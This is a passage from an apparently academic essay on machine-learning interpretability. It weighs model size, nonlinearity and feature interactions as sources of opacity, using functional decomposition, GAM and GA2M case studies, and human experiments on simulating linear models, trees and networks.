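Adding one property at a time can reveal only the properties that make a model opaque by themselves. If nonlinearity made a large model much harder to understand but not a small one, the test would still rule it out as a cause. Søgaard considers the objection that networks are opaque because they have all five properties at once, and gives two replies.

The first reply is that some networks lack one of the properties, and that other methods combine size, instrumentality and incrementality but are not generally considered opaque. Søgaard's example is the online random forest, which updates its trees as new data arrive. But if a large online forest is transparent, size is not enough to make a model opaque. Søgaard also says that small online forests are clearly transparent, which avoids the contradiction but no longer answers an objection about large models.

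Søgaard's second reply is a challenge to find a small model that is inference-opaque. He has found no example in the literature and proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that none exists. He acknowledges that he has not proved that size is the only sufficient cause, which would require ruling out every other candidate.

### Opacity that comes from training

Søgaard concludes that size does not determine training-opacity. Anyone can calculate any parameter of a Naive Bayes model by counting in the data, however many parameters it has. But even a neural network with only two parameters is training-opaque, because each parameter may have been adjusted on thousands of examples in an order that nobody recorded. Inference-opacity does not depend on how a network was trained. A randomly initialized network that happened to match a trained one exactly would be just as hard to understand.

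Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, study a broader problem, which they call learning opacity. It covers any failure to understand how a network's weights change during training, including why training is fast or slow and why it sometimes fails. They trace it to three features that training shares with complex systems in nature:

- Training is sensitive to its starting point. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which a change to one parameter of the distribution that supplies the initial weights decided whether training converged at all. In other experiments, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12 percentage points.
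- The weights affect one another through feedback. Each update moves a weight in the direction that reduces the error, but that direction depends on the current values of all the other weights.
- The result is sensitive to the data. In one experiment they cite, a change to a single training image, too small to see, flipped the network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity comes from the structure of the learning process, not from a lack of access or from cognitive limits. Their evidence on starting points and data is strong, but feedback alone cannot make learning opaque, because linear models can have it too. When a computer fits a linear model step by step to minimise squared error, each update also depends on all the other weights. Yet Lipton notes that for linear models researchers understand the shape of the error surface and can prove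 that training reaches a unique solution. Stein and Raidl connect sensitivity to the starting point with nonlinearity, so nonlinearity is a more plausible cause of opacity in training than size is.

They illustrate that sensitivity with a rule from population biology that repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). After ten repetitions, a starting value of 0.51 becomes 0.530, while 0.52 becomes 0.996.

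### One small rule, repeated twenty times

The same rule can be used to test Søgaard's hypothesis with an invented example. Suppose a lender scores applicants on one feature between 0 and 1, applies the rule 20 times, and approves anyone who ends above 0.5. The model has one feature and one parameter, the number 4. The lender refuses an applicant who starts at 0.51 and ends at 0.031, but approves one who starts at 0.510001 and ends at 0.586. The feature values that lead to approval fall into 524,288 separate ranges, with refusals in between.

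Anyone with a good calculator can run this model in 40 multiplications, so it is simulatable. But they can give no reason for either decision except the calculation itself. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic interpretation, which explains how a model's operations produce its answers, from functional interpretation, which concerns the whole relation between input and output. This model's mechanism is obvious, but the relation between its input and output is bewildering. A mathematician could explain the general pattern by showing that the rule amounts to doubling an angle 20 times, but no such shortcut is known when 3.9 replaces 4.

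Søgaard has an answer, because he counts a long sequence of steps as a form of size. There is precedent for this, since according to Doboszewski and Elder, Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity to philosophy for computer simulations with too many relevant steps for a person to follow. But a person can follow 20 steps, and their number alone cannot explain the difficulty. For example, replacing x by 0.9x + 0.05 twenty times is the same as replacing it once by about 0.12x + 0.44. Any chain of linear steps, however long, reduces to a single linear step, so length makes a chain harder to understand only if some of the steps are nonlinear.

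Some nonlinear steps are harmless, even when repeated. For x between 0 and 1, squaring 20 times gives x to the power of 1,048,576, which is almost zero unless x is extremely close to 1, and which never falls as x rises. By contrast, the rule 4x(1 − x) rises and then falls, so each repetition doubles the number of rises and falls in the result.

Søgaard might respond that the chain is a compressed form of something large. In a footnote he accepts that one network may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand, and that depth adds complexity through interactions, but he still attributes the opacity to size. To fit these examples, size would have to mean something like the number of rises and falls in the finished function. That number is 1 for the linear chain, 1 for repeated squaring and 1,048,576 for the lender's rule. It depends on the function's shape, and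 can never exceed 1 for a straight line. Size defined this way already includes nonlinearity, so the claim that only size causes opacity becomes largely a matter of definition.

The example of Model B does not depend on this redefinition. Model B is a single weighted sum with no chain of steps and no bends, yet its 3,000 contributions are too many for a person to take in at once. Size, measured by the number of contributing features, is therefore enough to prevent someone from grasping a whole prediction, even when every weight is easy to read.

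## The view that interactions between features make a model a black box

An analyst could read even a sum of 3,000 curves one curve at a time, but model E has no such curves, because the effect of travel spending depends on the other 2,999 features. On the interaction view, this dependence makes E a black box, and nonlinearity alone contributes little.

### Splitting a model into terms

Any prediction function equals a constant plus terms that each depend on one feature, terms that each depend on two, and so on up to a single term for all n features together:

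score = f₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + … + f₁…ₙ(x₁, …, xₙ)

Statisticians call this sum a functional decomposition, or functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance"). Models A, B and C need only the constant and the one-feature terms.

If the features vary independently of one another, a formula that Hoeffding published in 1948 gives every term. The constant is the average output. A one-feature term is the average output among cases with a given value of that feature, minus the constant. A two-feature term is the average output among cases with a given pair of values, minus the constant and both one-feature terms. In model D, if each flag is set for half of all applicants, the constant is 0.5. The average output is also 0.5 among applicants with the first flag set and among those without it, so that flag's own term is zero. The second flag's term is zero for the same reason. All the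 variation in the output therefore comes from the pair term, which adds 0.5 when exactly one flag is set and subtracts 0.5 otherwise.

Ten features give 10 one-feature terms, 45 pairs, 120 triples and so on, for a total of 1,023 terms, excluding the constant. In general, n features give 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so each extra feature roughly doubles the total.

| Features | One-feature terms | Pairs | All terms |
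|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 45 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 1,048,575 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,498,500 | about 10⁹⁰³ |

A reader can view a one-feature term as a curve and a two-feature term as a heat map, a grid whose colours show the contribution of each pair of values. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) calls such terms "intrinsically transparent" for this reason. Terms with three or more features have no equally simple picture. The argument for the interaction view is that an additive model with 20 features has 20 curves to look at, whereas a model with unrestricted interactions may have over a million terms, nearly all of them impossible to draw.

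### Additive models and selected pairs

A generalized additive model, or GAM, keeps only the constant and the one-feature terms, and may pass their sum through a link function as logistic regression does. Räz describes backfitting, a common way to fit a GAM. Backfitting starts with a rough guess for each term's curve. It then refits each curve in turn to whatever the others leave unexplained, and repeats this until the curves stop changing.

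Almost any method can produce the curves. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) train a separate neural network for each feature and add up the outputs. The result is a neural network with many parameters, but a reader can ignore them and look at one plot per feature. This is good evidence that neither curvature nor a large number of parameters is enough to hide what a model does with a feature.

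*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) uses GA2M, an extension of the GAM that adds a limited number of feature pairs. The algorithm first fits the best GAM it can. It then ranks all pairs of features by how well they account for the remaining errors, and adds the top k to the model. The value of k is chosen using tests on held-out data. Each term is a sum of shallow decision trees, averaged over many resampled versions of the training data. The spread between versions gives the curve its error bars.

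One of their curves shows how age affects the risk of dying from pneumonia. It is flat at about −0.25 for patients under 50, rises slowly until the mid-60s, then quickly, and levels off at about 0.35 from age 85. These values are added to the patient's score, which a logistic function then converts to a probability. Every curve averages zero over the training patients. If a patient's baseline risk is 10% and all the other terms are at zero, being under 50 lowers the risk to 8% and being over 85 raises it to about 14%. A reader can work this out without looking at any other graph. The curve also has a small jump at 67, which might reflect retirement and changes in insurance, and a drop after 100, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to the small number of patients that old.

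### Pneumonia and hospital readmission

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a system that learned rules from the same kind of data had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send such patients home would have endangered them.

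The project team could have corrected how the neural network handled asthma. They chose logistic regression instead because nobody could tell what other similar patterns the network contained, perhaps one for pregnant women.

Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their GA2M has 56 terms, one for each feature and one for each of 10 pairs of features, out of 1,035 possible pairs. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, but its effect now had its own graph, which a doctor could delete or redraw without changing the others. Two more graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Researchers on the earlier project had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that both have the same cause as the asthma pattern.

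They also compared the accuracy of several models on this task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not.

| Task | Logistic regression | GAM | GA2M | Random forest | LogitBoost (a boosting method) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
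| Pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8542 | 0.8576 | 0.8460 | 0.8493 |
| Readmission | 0.7523 | 0.7795 | 0.7833 | 0.7671 | 0.7835 |

Replacing weights with curves raised the AUC by 0.011 for pneumonia and 0.027 for the other task, and adding pairs raised it by less than 0.004 in both cases. The pneumonia gain would probably have been larger if the logistic regression had used the raw measurements. Medical experts had already divided the measurements into ranges, such as ten age bands, which let the model approximate a curve in steps. The random forest could use interactions of any order but still did worse than the GAM. Leaving out larger interactions therefore reduced accuracy very little, if at all, on these two tasks.

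The readmission model is a harder case for the interaction view. It has 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, and Caruana and colleagues call it "surprisingly intelligible". But they show only the six terms that add most to the risk of each of three patients, rather than going through the whole model. For a patient with a predicted risk of 93%, these include 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year, and large doses of an antibiotic.

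The six terms add about 1.5 points to this patient's score, which is almost 5 points above the score for the average rate of 8.9%. More than two thirds of the net difference therefore comes from terms that the figure leaves out. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't tell the full story, and estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for one patient. They also write that with many terms it becomes "infeasible for experts to examine all terms carefully". Because the model is additive, anyone can look up any term and rank the terms for a patient exactly. But the whole model is still too large to check, and the purpose of choosing a readable model for pneumonia was to allow that check. A harmful pattern like the one for asthma could go unnoticed among thousands of graphs.

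Caruana and colleagues also warn against reading the graphs as causal. The graphs, like the weights of a linear model, can change if the hospital adds or removes correlated features and retrains the model.

### Räz on four kinds of model

Räz compares linear models and small decision trees with two more general kinds, GAMs and MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines). MARS builds a model out of hinges. A hinge is zero on one side of a threshold and a straight line on the other, like the units of model E, except that it bends a single feature instead of a weighted sum of all of them. Starting from a constant, the computer repeatedly tries multiplying the terms it already has by new hinges and keeps the pair of new terms that reduces the error most. Afterwards it removes the terms that contribute least. A loan model built this way might include the term

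0.002 × (income − 60, or 0 if negative) × (20 − debt, or 0 if negative)

which rewards income above $60,000 only for applicants who owe less than $20,000. Anyone can sort the finished terms by the features they contain, and this gives a functional decomposition directly. The user can also cap the number of hinges in a product. A cap of one makes the model additive, and a cap of two allows only pairs.

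GAMs and MARS both extend linear models. A GAM allows almost any curve but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions but builds them from simple bent lines. Räz thinks people understand both in two stages, first using the formula to see which features act alone and which act together, and then plotting the separate terms.

Räz draws from these cases four properties that lower interpretability as they increase: the number of inputs, the size of the model, the nonlinearity of single-feature effects, and the order and complexity of interactions. Deep neural networks rank high on all four. Räz considers defining interpretability by the order of interactions alone, since interactions among more than two features can't be plotted, but rejects the idea. Even fairly small trees contain such interactions, and these are very simple, just a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. On this account, interactions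 affect interpretability but don't provide a single ranking of models.

### Measuring interactions separately from size and curvature

In *Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability*, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2019) measure similar properties with three numbers that anyone who can run a model can compute.

- The number of features used. The procedure takes a sample of cases, swaps one feature's value for another value from the data, and counts the feature if any prediction changes.
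- Interaction strength. The procedure estimates a curve for each feature by taking the average slope of the prediction at each value and adding up the slopes from left to right. It then adds the curves and the constant to get an additive copy of the model. Interaction strength is the copy's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the model's average prediction. An additive model scores 0.
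- Main-effect complexity. The procedure approximates each curve with straight segments until they account for 95% of its variance, and counts the parameters they need. The result is an average over the features, with more weight on features whose curves vary more. A linear model with numerical features scores 1.

Number of features, interaction strength and curvature are measured separately here. Models A and B both score 0 for interaction strength and 1 for main-effect complexity, and differ only in that A uses 3 features and B uses 3,000. Model C uses three features and has no interactions, but its U-shaped penalty gives it a higher main-effect complexity than A. The 2023 paper *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* also separates three properties, but it counts interactions instead of measuring their strength, and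 counts features with non-monotonic effects instead of measuring curvature.

The measures can reverse the usual ranking of model types. On a dataset about abalone, a kind of shellfish, a support vector machine and a random forest used the same eight features and had the same mean squared error. The support vector machine's main effects were straight lines, while the forest's had a complexity of 1.7. Interaction strength was 0.12 for the support vector machine and 0.30 for the forest. Molnar and colleagues suggest that one might prefer the support vector machine, although Zerilli ranks that type of model below random forests.

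They argue that low scores make post-hoc explanations shorter and more reliable. In a simulation, they plotted a feature's average effect for three models. The stronger the interactions, the less the average curve represented the curves for individual cases. With strong interactions, a feature can raise the prediction for one person and lower it for another, and the average curve doesn't show either effect.

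### Short models full of interactions

When its flags are independent and evenly split, Model D has an interaction strength of 1, because an additive copy does no better than guessing the average. Yet its rule can be stated in one sentence, and the interaction definition doesn't count D as a black box because its only interaction is between two features.

The interaction definition also classifies some other short rules as black boxes. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who earn over $50,000, owe less than $20,000 and have no late payments. Income affects the decision only if the applicant meets the other two conditions, so the decomposition contains a three-feature term and the checklist counts as a black box. For a checklist of ten conditions that vary independently, all 1,023 terms are non-zero, but an applicant can still check all ten conditions in a minute.

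Decision trees raise the same problem on real data. Molnar and colleagues fitted a tree of depth two, which has at most three questions, to a dataset on superconductors. The tree used three features and had an interaction strength of 0.22, while a random forest that used all 81 features had 0.25. On this view, the tree is almost as much a black box as the forest, although a person can follow it far more easily. Molnar and colleagues concede that short trees can score as complex because the measures ignore a model's structure.

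Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, offer a way to write some of these models compactly, by multiplying one-feature curves instead of adding them. The checklist becomes a single product, with a factor of 1 for each condition met and 0 for each condition failed. The interaction is as strong as before, but the reader again has one simple function per feature. Their method, Tensor Separation Learning, builds a model by adding and subtracting several products. It keeps every curve above zero because a negative factor would reverse the direction of all the others, much as each flag in D reverses the effect of the other. Size is still a problem, since they regard a sum of hundreds of terms as "effectively opaque" and want few products.

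A defender of the interaction view could say that only interactions with no short description, whether as a sum, a product or a small tree, make a model a black box. Model E would probably then count as a black box, and the checklist would not. But this definition depends on the length of the shortest description, and model B's 3,000 unrelated weights have no short description either. A better argument for the view is that interactions can make descriptions grow much faster. An additive model with ten features has at most ten curves, but a model in which those features interact freely can have over a thousand separate terms, so interactions can make a model hard to understand even when it has few features.

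### The same model with different interactions

The interaction definition also assumes that a model has a definite set of interactions. Schmid (2026) gives a counterexample in *Achieving interpretable machine learning by functional decomposition of black-box models*. The function X₁ + X₁X₂ can be split into a one-feature term X₁ and a pair term X₁X₂, or equally into a one-feature term 0.5X₁ and a pair term 0.5X₁ + X₁X₂. A further rule is therefore needed to determine how much of the function belongs to the interaction.

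The usual rule is that a term must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. A pair term then contains nothing that a curve for either feature could capture. Under this rule, the answer depends on the people to whom the lender applies the model, a point that *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees for functional ANOVA model* (2025) makes in general terms. Take model D again, with independent flags, but suppose 90% of applicants have a matching address. The average output is now 0.9 among applicants who have not moved and 0.1 among those who have. The second flag now has an effect of its own, which accounts for 64% of the variance in the output. The model has not changed, but its interaction strength has fallen from 1 to 0.36.

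When features are correlated, Hoeffding's formula no longer separates interactions from one-feature effects. The rule can still determine a single decomposition under certain conditions. Earlier work established that a unique decomposition exists when features are continuous with a fixed range and no combination of values is impossible or vanishingly rare. For this case, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) provides an explicit set of building blocks for each term, so the decomposition can be found by estimating coefficients.

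If some combinations never occur, the decomposition may not be unique even with the rule. Suppose every applicant who has moved has an address that fails to match, so that nobody has both flags set. For all existing applicants, model D then gives the same output as both flag 1 + flag 2, which has no interaction, and flag 1 + flag 2 − 2 × flag 1 × flag 2, which has a strong one. The data fit both formulas equally well. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) attributes this to the data rather than to any method, and says that it affects every such decomposition of sparse categorical data. A large table of yes-or-no features, such as a bank's records, is likely to lack many combinations.

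Kohler, Rügamer and colleagues (2025), in the paper behind Schmid's talk, use a rule that is easier to compute. It requires only that the sum of all the pair terms be uncorrelated with the sum of all the one-feature terms, and likewise at each higher level. Their method trains a neural additive model with interaction terms to copy the black box's predictions, then moves any effect that terms with fewer features can express out of the terms with more.

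### How much of a trained model is interaction

Once a rule is in place, researchers can measure the share of a model's variance due to one- and two-feature terms. Schmid calls this share the model's "degree of interpretability". In a random forest that predicts the health of streams around Chesapeake Bay, one-feature terms alone account for 90.8% of the variance.

Ferrere and colleagues tested boosted trees and neural networks on six datasets, including bicycle rentals, house prices and the superconductor data. One- and two-feature terms reproduced between 85% and 99% of the variance in the predictions. For the superconductor models, which have 81 features, one-feature curves alone reproduced 86% for the boosted trees and 89% for the neural network. Some of the remaining variance comes from estimation errors rather than larger interactions, since the same procedure recovered only 94% for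 a neural additive model of house prices, which has no interactions.

Other models depend on interactions much more. Molnar and colleagues searched for good models of white-wine quality, scored from 0 to 10. The most accurate, a set of boosted trees, had an average error of 0.41 and an interaction strength of 0.64. The best model with an interaction strength of at most 0.2 had an error of 0.52, and a model with linear effects and no interactions had an error of 0.58. Avoiding interactions increased error considerably more here than in the two hospital tasks, where it made little difference.

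A high share of variance is also an average over cases. If small terms account for 90% of a loan model's variance, the remaining terms can still decide the outcome for an applicant close to the threshold. An explanation based on the small terms would describe the model accurately in general but might give that applicant the wrong reason for the refusal.

The shares also describe the function that a model computes, regardless of how the model is written. A random forest whose predictions are 91% additive still consists of hundreds of trees, and a person can't see the curves by reading them. Bénard's TreeHFD algorithm recovers the curves from a sample of data by splitting each tree's predictions into terms and adding up the matching terms across trees. Bénard still calls tree ensembles black boxes, arguing that a single prediction takes thousands of operations and that nobody can grasp how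 they combine the inputs. A model can therefore have few important interactions and still need a separate procedure to reveal its simple structure.

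## Experiments on how well people follow linear, large and nonlinear models

If nonlinearity makes a model a black box, people should do worse with a small nonlinear model than with a linear model that has the same number of features. If size makes it a black box, they should do worse as a linear model gains features. If interactions make it a black box, people should have little trouble with curved effects unless the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions by giving people a model and asking them to use it.

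Most of the experiments use a simulation task, in which a person sees a model and a case and has to predict the model's output. The person's score measures how simulatable the model is in practice. In a common variant, the person knows the output for one case and has to predict what happens to the output when one feature changes.

### Two weights or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. Everyone saw the same eight features of each apartment, including its size, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. One group worked without a model. The other four groups had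 a model that used either two or all eight features, with its weights either visible or hidden.

The two-feature model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The eight-feature model kept these three numbers and added weights for the other six features. Both models are linear, so the "black box" in this experiment is a black box only under the access definition, because participants could not see its weighted sum. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for each of the ten ordinary apartments in the test. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach stress in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* that this design lets researchers attribute any difference between the groups to how they presented the model.

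Participants practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's prediction and the real price for each, and then guessed what the model would predict for new ones. People who saw two weights came closest, and people who saw eight did worse than people who saw none. A second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers divided prices by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country, produced the same pattern.

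The model was linear throughout, so nonlinearity cannot explain why eight visible weights were harder to use than two. The number of features can, although the researchers singled out the eight-weight group only after seeing the results. They also note that the eight-feature model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to correct for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, and that this may have confused people. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from that one weight rather than from the number of weights.

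The task also required participants to work out the whole sum. Nobody asked them how much an extra bathroom adds to the prediction, which anyone who could see the weights could have read off the screen. The result is therefore compatible with Zerilli's claim that people can still inspect a large linear model part by part.

### Noticing a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also tested whether visible weights help people catch errors. One test apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, which is $700,000 more than it gives for the same apartment with one bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights made estimates closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

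Whether visible weights made people worse at correcting the model depended on the procedure. In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates for all the apartments before they learned about the model, and seeing its weights made no significant difference to how well they corrected it. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model, and half of them saw a warning in red that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People with visible weights again did worse without the warning, but the difference was not significant among those who saw it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overload people, who then fail to notice that the apartment is unusual.

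The researchers had designed the strange apartments by reading the model's weights. They could see that the model added $350,000 to the predicted price for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and they remark that a black box would have made this analysis harder. Visible weights therefore helped experts look for a flaw, even though they hindered lay people estimating a price. On ordinary apartments, people who saw a two-feature model's weights followed its predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature model, although on average they would have done better to adopt the predictions unchanged.

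### Trees, logistic regression and neural networks

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with three units per layer. They recruited 1,000 people through the research platform Prolific and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an addition check and said they had tried their best. Each person worked with one model of each type. The models came from artificial data with two, three or five features, so nobody could rely on knowledge of the subject.

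The tree appeared as a flow chart, and the other two models as worksheets with a blank for every multiplication and sum. Participants first worked out whether the model's output would be yes or no for one case. They then gave the output for a case with one feature changed. This time they could see their earlier working but had no new blanks to fill in.

| Model | Correct on the first case | Correct after one feature changed | Correct on both |
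|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and about 25% in the last.

People did best with the tree, even though it is nonlinear and its output can jump at every threshold. This fits poorly with a simple version of the view that nonlinearity makes a model hard to follow. But people only had to compare numbers to use the tree, whereas the worksheets required multiplication. The logistic worksheet also required people to calculate the S-shaped curve, which was unnecessary for a yes-or-no answer because any total above zero means yes.

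On the first case, the neural network was not significantly harder than logistic regression. The worksheet reduced both models to arithmetic, with more of it for the network. When one feature changed, the gap became significant, and accuracy on the network was no better than guessing. Local-to-global inference should help most with this kind of question. In a logistic example from Slack and colleagues, one feature has a weight of 0.2, so raising it by 4 adds 0.8 to the total whatever the other features are. In their network example, a feature falls from −85 to −89. Two units in the first layer change, but the answer stays the same, and a reader has to check the cut-offs to discover that every unit in the second layer outputs zero before and after.

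The network's extra length could also explain the gap. Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In a tree, reaching an answer takes 17 operations after five questions and 32 after ten. Accuracy on trees clearly fell as the count rose, but there was no clear trend within logistic regression or neural networks. Every network took more operations than any of the logistic models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of form. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a network. Slack and colleagues note that they did not test trees or logistic regressions of that length.

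### The S-shaped curve by itself

Dervovic and colleagues came closer to isolating nonlinearity. They took logistic models with two features and made a second version of each with their straight-line replacement for the S-shaped curve:

probability = 0.5 + score / 5.2, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

The number 5.2 comes from a proof about which function made of three straight pieces is closest to the logistic curve in squared error. The replacement works on any already trained logistic model, and on any additive model that uses the same curve.

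For the applicant who scores 0.2 under model A, the new formula gives a 54% chance of repayment instead of 55%. An extra $20,000 of income adds 19 percentage points for anyone who stays below the cut-off. A score of zero still means 50%, so the lender's decisions do not change. The drawback is that extreme scores become certainties. Every score above 2.6 means a 100% chance of repayment, although the logistic curve gives only 93% at 2.6. On one set of loan data, two of the converted models returned exactly 0 or 1 for about 80% of cases. Across several public datasets on credit and bankruptcy, however, the conversion lowered the AUC by no more than about 0.003.

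The participants were AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan Chase, where the people who ran the study also worked. Of 101 people who received the survey, 46 responded, and the analysis covers 36 of them. In six scenarios, participants saw the weights of a logistic model and of its straight-line version, the values of the two features, and both outputs. One feature then changed, and they had to predict whether each output would rise or fall, and by how much. They saw three worked scenarios first, but nobody told them what kind of model either set of weights belonged to.

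People did only slightly better with the straight-line version when asked about the direction of the change, but much better when asked about its size. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference in success rates were 3 to 16 percentage points for direction and 23 to 50 points for size. Most answers about the straight-line models were correct, while the most common response for the logistic models was "don't know". The participants hardly noticed the difference. When asked which model was easier to use, most chose neither, 13 chose the straight-line version and one chose the logistic model.

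The two versions have the same features, no interactions in the score, and weights that differ only by a constant factor, so model size cannot explain the gap. The pattern also fits the argument about monotonicity. Increasing a feature moves the output of both versions in the direction of its weight's sign, but the amount depends on the starting point only in the logistic version.

An important weakness of this design as a test of understanding is that participants saw the weights but not the formula that turns them into a probability. Someone who knows the logistic formula can calculate the right answer, although Dervovic and colleagues describe the calculation as laborious. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a curve makes weights misleading when people read them directly, but weaker evidence that people could not follow a small curved model even if they were shown all of it.

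### Curves with turns, and pairs of features

Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, measured how much mental effort the graphs of additive models seem to require. They used 144 curves and removed the labels so that only the shape mattered. Fifty-seven people who had passed a test of reading line graphs rated the effort from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high).

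The best predictor was the number of turning points, meaning peaks and troughs. It accounted for 86% of the variation in the average ratings through the formula

effort = 1.72 + 1.38 × ln(1 + turning points)

A straight line and a curve that never stops rising both have no turning points, and both get a predicted effort rating of 1.7. Model C's penalty for debt has one turning point and gets 2.7, and a jagged graph with 50 gets 7.1. On this measure, changes of direction add effort, but curvature alone does not. The ratings are people's own impressions of single graphs, but in a preliminary analysis Kruschel and colleagues also found that more people misread values from graphs with higher predicted ratings.

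A small experiment on interactions casts doubt on Bénard's view that pair terms are transparent. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces a model that avoids heat maps by giving a feature several curves, each for a different group of cases. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days, which peaks at commuting times, and another for days off, which has a single broad peak around midday.

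Twenty-five people, from novices to experts in machine learning, answered questions about the effect of the hour, once using these curves and once using a GA2M, which displayed the same effect with a curve plus heat maps. They got 54% right with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. When asked how long the prediction would take to fall, they scored 40% and 12%. Expertise did not help with the heat maps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert scored 65% with the curves and 31% with the maps. The researchers did not balance the order of the two displays, so practice may account for some of the gap.

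If the result holds up, limiting a model to pairs of features does not ensure that people can read it, even though such a model is not a black box under the interaction definition. People can follow the same dependence more easily as two labelled curves than as a heat map, so part of the difficulty comes from the display rather than the interaction.

### Which additions slow readers down

A model can grow in several ways, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much harder each makes a model to follow in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. They wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine had learned them by studying aliens. A line might recommend dairy or vegetables for an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy when it rains. Half the experiments were about food and half about medicine, and the invented setting kept participants from using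 prior knowledge. Of 900 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, 367 passed the practice questions and were included in the analysis.

Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or decided whether a change in the alien's situation would alter it. Some rule sets included intermediate concepts, combinations of conditions that several lines use. The table gives the extra time participants took to answer correctly, as a range across the food and medicine versions.

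| Change to the rules | Extra seconds |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 |
| One more item in each line's recommendation | 1.6 to 2.4 |
| One more intermediate concept | about 6 |
| Defining the concepts separately by name, instead of writing them out in the lines | 8 to 13 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 0.9 to 1.9 |

An additional concept slowed people as much as five or six additional lines. Repetition had no statistically significant effect in either version, and lines and items had significant effects in only one. People were faster with fewer, longer lines, although Lage and colleagues had expected separate names to save time by breaking the reasoning into smaller steps.

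None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules took longer without producing more errors. Questions about a changed situation, however, produced more errors than simple predictions.

These rule sets were all nonlinear, so the experiment provides no evidence about linear models. It suggests that counting a model's parts is a poor way to measure its size. Each unit in a neural network resembles an intermediate concept, because the reader has to work out its value before using it in the next step. A network may therefore be harder to follow than a single weighted sum with the same number of multiplications. The finding supports a version of the size view in which nested steps count for more than parallel ones.

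### When random forests did as well as simple models

In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) challenged the assumption that people understand some types of model better than others. They ran two studies with 168 people each. In one, education workers used models that predict whether a Portuguese student will fail the final year. In the other, real estate workers used models that predict whether a house in King County, Washington, is worth at least $645,000.

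Each participant worked with one interpretable model and one random forest. The interpretable model was either a linear regression, shown with its formula, or a decision tree, shown with its diagram. The forest was shown with or without a SHAP explanation. For every model, participants also saw a general description and a ranking of its most important features. They then predicted the model's output for one student or house and named the feature that mattered most to the model overall.

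Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between forests and interpretable models on either task. Participants predicted a forest's answers best, without SHAP in the education study and with SHAP in the housing study. They also rated the interpretable models as more confusing. Participants were worst at identifying the most important feature with decision trees, because they often chose the feature at the top of the diagram even when another mattered more.

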